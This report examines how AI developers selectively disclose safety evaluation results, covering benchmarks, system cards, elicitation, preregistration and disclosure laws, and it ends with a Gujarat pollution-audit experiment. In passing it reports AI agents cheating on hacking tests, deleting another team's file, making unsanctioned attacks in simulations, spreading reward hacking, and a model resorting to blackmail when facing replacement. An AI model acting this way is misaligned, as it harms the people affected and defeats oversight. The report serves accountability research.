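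New votes would not stop developers from tailoring models to Arena's voters. Keeping test questions secret, a common defence against such tailoring on ordinary benchmarks, may not always work. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, replacing public tests with private ones narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks. The gap widened on the other three, where the private tests gave more credit for skills that developers had already concentrated on. Arena's prompts come from its users, and the companies with the most models on the site see the most prompts. Of the rules above, only a cap on private variants would directly reduce that advantage.

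## What AI developers publish about their safety tests

On Arena, an outsider at least runs the test. For a system card, the developer usually picks the tests, runs them and interprets the results. Customers want high scores in maths and coding, and the developer can impress them by choosing benchmarks that suit its model. People worried about danger hope for low scores on tests of whether the model can help make a virus or break into a network, and the developer can reassure them by not trying very hard on those tests.

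### Benchmarks that only one company mentions

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced 139 model releases in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared for only one release. About one in seven appeared in announcements from four or more developers. The most popular, a maths competition called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of announcements, and the fifteenth most popular, HMMT 2025, appeared in 16.0%.

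Missing scores are therefore normal, which makes it easier for a developer to hide a bad one. In Dye's model, if quality is evenly spread, the share of silent sellers who are hiding something equals the share of all sellers who disclose. By that rule, developers would have withheld a result in 47% of the announcements without an AIME 2025 score, but in only 16% of those without an HMMT 2025 score. These figures are only illustrative, because maths tests don't apply to some of the models announced, such as image generators.

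Developers also describe the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests coding, but Baack and colleagues found that only 53.7% of announcements presented it as a coding test. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes called it a reasoning test, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores may be comparing different skills.

None of this proves that developers are hiding bad results. Many of the benchmarks are new (28.1% were published in 2025), and new benchmarks take time to spread. The study also covers launch announcements rather than system cards, where developers put most of their safety results. But Baack and colleagues think the companies probably ran more benchmarks than they announced.

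Outsiders do little to fill the gaps. *Evaluation Cards* found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Scores can differ without dishonesty. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* explains that any two scores are hard to compare because testers make choices at every stage, such as how to word the prompt.

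Readers could allow for such choices if developers disclosed them, but developers rarely do. *Evaluation Cards* looked at results that both a developer and an outsider had reported, and checked whether each had stated the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The outsiders had stated 16.6% of these settings and the developers 0.0%.

### Scores that don't lead to the conclusion

In system cards, developers usually report some tests of dangerous capabilities and then conclude that the model is safe enough to release. Stein-Perlman (2025) argues in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that the test results often don't support this conclusion.

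OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, gave results from four tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI said the first was reaching saturation, meaning o3 did too well for the test to measure much more. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models were only "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It didn't explain why these scores fell short of the danger level, or what scores would have reached it.

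Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave no human scores for comparison. Anthropic listed thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't say what the thresholds meant or which tests its decision depended on. For one set of three simulated networks, it wrote only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all three. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of them, so Opus 4 must have done very well.

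Sometimes a company leaves out a caveat it has given before. In its report on Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that a biology test called LAB-Bench had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. In its report on the Claude 4 models, Anthropic said they were below the threshold on this test but didn't repeat the warning. Both statements may be true, but someone who read only the newer report would find the result more reassuring than Anthropic had thought justified a few months earlier.

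Stein-Perlman finds that the main omission is the rule that connects the scores to the conclusion. A company that hasn't set such a rule in advance can look at a high score and decide that the threshold for danger must be higher still. Researchers do something similar when they choose a trial's main measure after seeing the data. A company can fix this with little effort by writing down how it interprets each result and what would change its mind.

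One reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended the high thresholds, arguing that a model can do well on current tests and still be little use to a real attacker, because the tests don't require it to remember things over a long project or learn on the job. This is quite plausible, but a company that believes it should say so in its report and name a test it would take seriously.

### How hard the company tried

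A low score on a dangerous-capability test can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation. It can fail because testers withhold a useful tool, or because the model stops too early or puts a correct answer in the wrong format. Real users can often fix such problems. Stein-Perlman gives three cases in which better elicitation or more generous scoring made a large difference.

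| Test | Lower score | Higher score | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21 | 0.51 | Anthropic ran the first test; METR, a non-profit evaluator, ran the second |
| Hacking tasks, a Meta model | 5% | 100% | Other researchers repeated Meta's test with better elicitation |
| AI research tasks, a Google DeepMind model | About 0.15 | About 0.72 | DeepMind first counted one attempt, then several |

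Stein-Perlman picked these cases because they were bad, and says there is too little public information for a systematic study. Anthropic also warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous, even though the test meant to show this had badly underestimated it.

Extra attempts can make a model look better on Arena, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, a model looks safer if it gets only one attempt. Several attempts give a better idea of the danger, because someone planning an attack can ask again and keep the best answer. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task because it thought developers could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one with little work.

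Scores can also be too high because models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published pass rates near 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, without checking whether the model had cheated. Kouremetis, who works at the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts and checked all 1,518 transcripts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed in 41.5% of runs, but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answers from the test's files.

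This doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 cheated in Anthropic's own runs. If it did cheat, the missing check made the model look more dangerous than it was, so Anthropic had little reason to leave the check out to appear safe. The omission was probably an oversight, but readers still can't tell what the score means, and a high hacking score may appeal to customers who want help with security.

### Before and after safeguards

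Developers add safeguards to a model before release, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering out harmful answers. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should test a model with and without these safeguards and report both results.

Safety test results can mislead when developers publish only those with safeguards or only those without. Imagine two models that each give useful help with 2% of dangerous requests when safeguards are on. Without safeguards, Model A helps with 80% and Model B with 3%. If the developers publish only the results with safeguards, the models look equally safe, but someone who steals Model A or gets around its filters could get help with most dangerous requests, while Model B would give them almost none. Publishing only the results without safeguards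 would make Model A look unfit for release, even though an ordinary user would get no more dangerous help from it than from Model B.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed leading developers' safety disclosures and found that the developers rarely evaluated both versions. The results the developers reported were often too vague to help policymakers, and their methods weren't standardised.

As models have improved, developers have had more reason to report both how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards and how often those safeguards fail. A developer whose model can't help with a biological weapon doesn't need to say much about its filters. But Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities, so its claim that the model was safe to release depended on the safeguards. Readers need both pieces of information to judge such a claim.

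The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release with the filters for hacking turned off. It asked the model to carry out a hacking evaluation and watched whether it would attack targets it had no permission to touch. Another AI simulated everything the model did, so nobody was harmed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. AISI published these results in September, although they reflected badly on OpenAI.

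In December, AISI published a test of whether three OpenAI models could break into a well-defended simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the results don't reflect what the public version would do, because the safeguards were off. A second set of results with the safeguards on would be useful. Without it, readers have to guess how much the safeguards reduce the risk from the released model.

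### What developers have good reason to withhold

A full account of a test for biological weapons might teach somebody how to make such a weapon. A list of the prompts that got past a filter would help people get past it, at least until the developer fixed it. Companies also have commercial secrets, such as how they train their models and what they plan to release next.

Independent testers withhold information too. The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety results, in December 2026. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Bowen and colleagues suggest a reasonable compromise, in which companies give approved government bodies their results both with and without safeguards and meet a minimum standard of disclosure to the public. Secrecy is easy to justify for questions and transcripts, but much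 harder for how many tests a company ran or whether its model crossed a threshold the company had set.

Developers deserve credit for publishing so much without being forced to. OpenAI volunteered that its models were close to a dangerous level in biology. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 spent about 30 pages on the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and disclosed that Claude had resorted to blackmail in a test where developers were about to replace it. Readers complained that the report gave few details, and Anthropic later published a fuller account. California law now requires some of this reporting, but these reports came out before the law took effect.

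Openness also attracts criticism. Stein-Perlman could compare Anthropic's score on the AI research tasks with METR's only because Anthropic had published its score. A company that published nothing would have avoided this criticism, and if critics mostly target the companies that publish results, they discourage those companies from publishing. It would be better if critics objected to a missing report at least as strongly as to a weak one.

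Some developers can be criticised for late or missing reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its model card, a short version of a system card, about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told the news site TechCrunch that it wasn't a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. Concerns about misuse and commercial secrecy don't explain Google's delay, since it did eventually publish the card. A developer that decides for itself which releases count as experimental or below the frontier also decides which ones need a report.

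### A measure proposed by a rival

Comparison would be easier if developers all reported the same measure. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ words that actually came next, its perplexity is

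$$(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N)^{-1/N}.$$

A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words.

Four days later Anthropic published its own figures in Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. Kaplan also argued against relying on the measure, because it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. It's unusual for a company to report its results on a test that a competitor chose and that it argues against in the same document, and doing so makes it hard to accuse the company of picking a flattering measure.

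Companies could still be selective about what they report. Perplexity depends on the text, and a model predicts text it saw in training unusually well, so companies would need to agree on a passage that nobody had trained on. They would also have to count words the same way, since models split text into pieces differently. A company that then reported nothing would stand out, because everyone would know it could easily run the test. But perplexity is a poor measure of safety. It doesn't show whether a model would help a terrorist or cheat on a task, so companies would still need to report tests for those.

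### An outsider who runs the same tests on everyone

Gray Swan's researchers write safety benchmarks, run new models from all the main developers on them, and say that they publish every result. At launch, their tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

One benchmark uses 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) cheat. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that did this by deleting a large file another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

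The large gaps are probably real, but the small ones are uncertain. With its margin of error, Opus 5.5's score ranges from 1.2% to 7.8%. The top of that range is just below Gemini 4 Neon's score, which also has a margin of error.

The ranking changes from one benchmark to another. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If each developer could choose which of the two results to publish, OpenAI would publish its result on cheating, Google would publish its result on prompt injection, and both would look like leaders in safety. Gray Swan publishes both, so customers can also see the result each company would have left out.

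The tracker also measures how well safeguards hold against people seeking help with chemical weapons. Attempts to get past them succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once within about 50 tries against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and developers can ban them, but the calculation suggests that a low success rate per attempt is only modestly reassuring. The harm from a success depends on what the model knows without its safeguards, which is the other half of what Bowen and colleagues ask for.

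Even when every result is published, some tests may not have been run on every model. In early December the tracker had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Gemini 4 Neon, although Google had released Neon only a day after OpenAI released Astra. The cheating benchmark covered 20 models and the chemical one covered 54. Anyone can see which benchmarks haven't been run on a model because the full list is public, but readers of a system card have no such list to check against.

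Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Arena has a similar conflict. Gray Swan is also developing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. There is no obvious sign of favouritism so far, since prompt injection attacks on one of Nvidia's models succeeded 94.3% of the time. But because Gray Swan earns some of its income from developers, it might be tempted to drop a benchmark that embarrasses its best customers.

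### Writing the test down first

An outside tracker can test only what it can access, usually the finished product. For tests inside a company, one proposal is to borrow preregistration from drug trials. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for researchers who study how AI agents behave, and most of it would also suit a developer's safety tests.

Vaccaro demonstrates the problem with an experiment on anchoring, the tendency to make a guess too close to a number one has just seen. The experiment ran in 2,430 versions, which differed in the model, the instructions, the wording and similar choices. Depending on the version, AI models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present their agreement as a robust finding. Each extra version takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can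 easily try many.

The template therefore asks for the exact model version, the full prompt, the limits on time and retries, the main measure, and the rule for interpreting it. Researchers who plan to test several models must list them in advance and report them all. They must also say how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. An entry for a developer's hacking test might look like this:

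| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Checkpoint 41, without safeguards and in the form that customers will get |
| Test set | 40 hacking tasks, version 3, all of which count |
| Attempts | Ten per task; one honest success solves the task, and staff check successes for cheating |
| Help given to the model | Standard hacking tools, no internet, four hours per attempt, attached prompt |
| Earlier runs | Two, on checkpoints 32 and 38, with scores attached |
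| Threshold | 20 tasks solved without safeguards, which is what a professional team manages |
| Publication | Both scores within 30 days, whatever they are. If the model reaches the threshold, the company says so before release and publishes its tests of the safeguards |

The number of attempts alone could decide the outcome. Suppose the model has a 7% chance of solving each task on any one attempt. With one attempt per task, it would solve about 3 of the 40 on average. With ten independent attempts, it would have a 52% chance of solving each task at least once and would solve about 21 on average, just over the threshold. A developer that could choose the number of attempts after testing could truthfully report either figure.

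A developer could still run the test in secret and register it only if the model passes. Vaccaro accepts that dishonest people can lie about their earlier runs, but thinks a dated record makes lying riskier. This protection seems weaker for AI than for drugs. A drug company can't secretly run a large trial, because it needs hundreds of patients and their doctors, whereas an AI developer can run 40 hacking tasks overnight. Registration would be stronger if an outsider wrote the tasks and held them until the developer had registered its entry. The developer couldn't rehearse on those tasks, although it could still practise on similar ones.

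Vaccaro quotes economists who draw the opposite conclusion from the low cost. Horton and colleagues doubt that preregistration has much benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. If anyone can repeat a study, they can check whether it holds up. This is a fair argument for studies of public models, but it doesn't help much with a developer's most important safety tests, which outsiders can't repeat because they can't get the version of the model without safeguards.

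A strict plan could also discourage testers from following up unexpected results, and some of the worst behaviour of AI models has been unexpected. Vaccaro's template allows unplanned tests as long as researchers label them as exploratory. A developer should be free to run as many of these as it likes, but it shouldn't use a reassuring one to replace a registered test that went badly.

Preregistration is already practical for research on AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. They found that 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted went on to cheat. Preregistration would be complemented by reporting templates such as *Evaluation Cards*, which covers the content of published reports and leaves promises made before a test to separate registries. A reader could then compare the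 two.

Somebody would have to do that, and few people would do work as slow as the COMPare team's on drug trials for every system card. AI models could now do most of it, as long as the entries are specific.

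## What disclosure laws require of AI developers

Three American states have passed laws that require AI developers to publish some safety information, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act. Neither the state laws nor the code requires developers to publish a list of every evaluation they have run. The European code comes closest, but the full results go to a regulator, not the public.

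The state laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The laws usually would not cover a test of whether a model gives bad medical advice.

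| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Public | Framework; summaries of assessments under it | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, if needed to reduce risks |
| Only for the authority | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Same | Same | Results of all relevant evaluations; incident reports |
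| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 10 days for the gravest |
| What the developer may redact | Trade secrets; matters of security or public safety | Same | Same | In the regulator's copy, only what national security law requires |
| Who chooses the evaluations | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, to the code's standards and usually with outside evaluators |
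| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Summaries under the developer's own framework

The core of SB 53 is section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results of those assessments, and to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The developer can meet these requirements by including all of this information in a system card.

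On a plain reading, a developer can't summarise only the flattering assessments, because the duty covers every assessment it made under the framework. But the developer writes the framework. If the framework promises three biology tests and staff also run two harder ones, on which the model does alarmingly well, the law doesn't clearly require the developer to mention the extra two. It also doesn't require a summary to say how many attempts were made or which version of the model was tested.

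A company must describe in its framework how it sets its danger thresholds. This requirement partly addresses Stein-Perlman's complaint that developers don't explain how they get from scores to conclusions. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it has moved a threshold, much as they can see edits to a trial's registry entry.

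Less is public about models that a company uses only internally. The company must publish a report once it makes a model available to others. Until then, it sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The full text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts these summaries and reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. It also excludes from those incidents any deception by a model in a test designed to elicit it. This exclusion seems sensible, since developers might otherwise avoid such tests, but it means that the public has to rely on the developer's summaries for the results.

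An employee may be the only person able to reveal that a developer left out a test. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff for telling the state attorney general about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. An employee who knows only that the company left out two awkward tests might not be able to show either. Illinois has similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none of its own.

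The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, but it also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules and consider further publication requirements. The office could probably use this power to require a list of evaluations without a new law.

New York nearly required something close to such a list. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have made developers record the specific tests and results used in any assessment, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The record would not have been public, but a regulator investigating a company would have known what to ask for. The amended act has no such requirement. It also cuts the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In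 *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes partly to pressure from the technology industry.

### What the Illinois audit checks

Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit covers compliance with the section of the law on frameworks and reports. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the framework is adequate or whether the models are safe. This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a company that follows a weak framework could pass with a dangerous model, while one that commits to twenty demanding tests and skips three might fail.

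The audit could still expose selective disclosure. The same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an audit of compliance should cover those too. The auditor gets access to all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The auditor could compare the company's internal test records with its summaries and report any bad results the summaries left out. An auditor with a narrower reading of the task might only check that each required document exists. The law requires a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied", which allows either approach.

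The developer chooses and pays the auditor. It can't make payment depend on the findings, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. But a developer that dislikes a report can hire a different auditor the following year, which gives an auditor who wants to keep the client a reason to soften its findings.

The developer also controls much of what happens to the report. It can stop the auditor from copying documents or taking notes. It has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version, and to send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the full report, the developer can redact that too, so perhaps nobody outside the company and the audit firm will see all of it.

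Reports that discuss weapons or security flaws need redactions, but a company can also use them to hide embarrassing findings. Illinois requires the developer to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends a stronger rule for evaluators who work inside a company. The company could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, and the evaluators would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any redaction affected the report's conclusions.

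### What the European regulator receives

The EU's rules for safety tests are in a chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, and developers can show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways. Its drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, normally by the time it releases the model. The report must include "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", meaning the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. It must also explain how the company scored the tests, how it elicited the model's abilities, and how the model compares with humans where such figures exist. The company must compare the risk when safeguards are on with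 the risk when the model's abilities are fully elicited, which is close to what Bowen and colleagues asked for. It must also justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable and state what would undermine that justification.

The code also requires at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection matters because a company that picked its own examples could pick the reassuring ones. Five is a small number, though. If a tenth of the transcripts show a problem, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is

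$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41.$$

The AI Office can ask for more, and 29 samples would raise the chance to 95%.

The weak point is the word "relevant", because the company makes the first judgement about which evaluations are relevant, and the AI Office may not know about the ones it leaves out. The office would have a good case against a company that omitted an obviously relevant failure, but it would first have to discover the omission. The code's chairs and vice-chairs thought the office had excellent staff but too few of them, and backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

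Outsiders must normally carry out some of the evaluations as well. A company is exempt if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already assessed as safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company chooses the evaluators and must explain its choice. It must give them enough time and access to test properly, including access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and it may not study their test runs without permission.

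The public gets much less information than the regulator does. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies publish summaries only when needed to reduce risks. A customer choosing between two models might learn more from a good voluntary system card than from the summaries published under the code.

### When silence is illegal

Some older laws already apply to what developers leave out. They generally treat a half-truth, a true statement that misleads by omission, much more severely than silence.

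The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Its 1983 policy statement on deception covers omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important. In 1984, the FTC ruled on a case against International Harvester, which had failed to warn farmers adequately that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors' tanks. The FTC held that this silence wasn't deceptive, because a seller who says nothing creates no false impression unless the circumstances give the silence a particular meaning. It instead found the company's conduct unfair, a finding that requires serious harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid.

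A developer that advertises a model as safe based on six good tests, while hiding fourteen bad ones, could therefore face a deception claim. If it had advertised nothing about safety, the FTC would probably have to argue unfairness instead. In the economic theory of unravelling, by contrast, buyers draw conclusions from a seller's silence because they know the seller has evidence.

The FTC is now investigating AI developers under these powers. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) adds that other AI companies have received demands for testimony. An investigation doesn't mean any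 of them broke the law. The FTC can demand internal documents, which could reveal tests that nobody outside the companies knew about.

Securities law similarly distinguishes pure silence from half-truths. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. The company hadn't discussed a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel, and its share price later fell sharply. The Supreme Court held unanimously that investors can't sue over pure silence under Rule 10b-5(b), the main rule against misleading statements to investors, even if another rule required disclosure. They can sue only if the omission made a statement misleading. The Court compared pure silence to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert.

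This now matters for Anthropic, which became a listed company in November 2026. If a listed developer says a model passed its safety tests but conceals that it failed one, investors can argue that the statement was a half-truth. They would also have to prove that the failed test was important to investors, that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, and that they lost money because they were misled. If the developer said nothing about its tests, a claim under this rule would fail.

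The law is stricter about the documents a company files to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue if a registration statement leaves out an important fact that the rules required it to contain. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also enforce its disclosure rules itself. However, these laws protect investors, and a test result can matter a great deal to public safety without affecting the shares' value.

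Because the law treats half-truths differently from silence, a developer that publishes a detailed system card, with dozens of statements that someone could challenge as half-truths, is more exposed than one that publishes a vague page. Laws like SB 53 reduce the advantage of being vague by setting a minimum that every large developer must publish. They also ban misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that left out a test because it honestly and reasonably thought it unimportant would probably not break the law.

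### Too weak or too burdensome?

Some supporters of disclosure doubt it is enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in the leading developers, because many important details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, an earlier bill the governor vetoed.

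The size of the fines supports this view. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year could pay a $1 million fine with less than an hour's revenue, while the European maximum for that company would be $300 million. A developer with a result bad enough to delay a major release could easily decide that the smaller fine was worth paying, although a public lawsuit would also harm its reputation. As with US trial-reporting law, much will depend on whether anyone enforces the rules.

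Others think such rules ask too much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul objected to the original RAISE Act because it imposed broad obligations without being specific enough. Meta refused to sign the European code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, which can be expensive for a company that must follow all of them.

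The complaint that state laws form a patchwork seems fairly weak so far, because the three states copied most of their wording from one another. A developer that already publishes a framework and system cards has little more to write, and the Illinois audit is the main extra burden. Adding a list of evaluations would take very little work, since a company could give each test's name and date and keep the details confidential. The economists' worry that disclosure duties discourage testing is more serious, because none of the state laws specifies which tests a developer must run.

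Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants much stronger legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. It would also let the government block risky training, and might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Of these measures, outside testing would reduce selective disclosure the most, provided the developer didn't choose the tests or the testers.

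David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that big companies want rules that hold back their competitors. It's reasonable to be suspicious when a company helps to design its own regulation, and a power to block training could harm a developer far more than any reporting duty. But the plan is aimed at frontier companies, so Anthropic would be among the first it burdens. Regulatory capture is also hard to see in the parts about outside testing and embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for Anthropic to hide bad results.

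## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Under the Illinois law, AI developers will choose and pay their own auditors, as factories in the Indian state of Gujarat once did for pollution audits. Researchers working with Gujarat's regulator changed this arrangement for half of a group of plants, then checked the auditors' reports against independent measurements.

### Auditors hired by the plants

In 1995 farmers sued the state for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering yearly audits of the plants most likely to pollute. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

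The court tried to limit conflicts of interest. According to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. A plant that skipped its audit could lose its water and electricity. But plants still chose their auditors and negotiated the price.

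Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but properly auditing a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. The regulator barely reviewed the reports because it didn't trust them. Industry then asked the court to scrap the audits because the regulator wasn't acting on the reports.

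Under this system, auditors could win business by being known as lenient, so a plant that hired a lenient auditor didn't have to hide any readings.

### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

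1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover a proper audit of an average plant and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings again, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
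4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

A 20% chance of a check is a serious threat to anyone who cheats often. If the checks are independent, an auditor who invents readings at ten plants has a $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$ chance of facing at least one check.

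Late in the second year, the engineers also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't expect this, and it didn't affect their pay, so comparing their reports with the engineers' measurements shows how they behaved when they thought nobody would check.

### Readings just below the limit

The legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from a boiler's chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were at 75% to 100% of this limit and 7% were above it. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

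| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, by auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, by engineers | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limits, by auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings of all pollutants within the limits, by engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Gap between auditors and engineers, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

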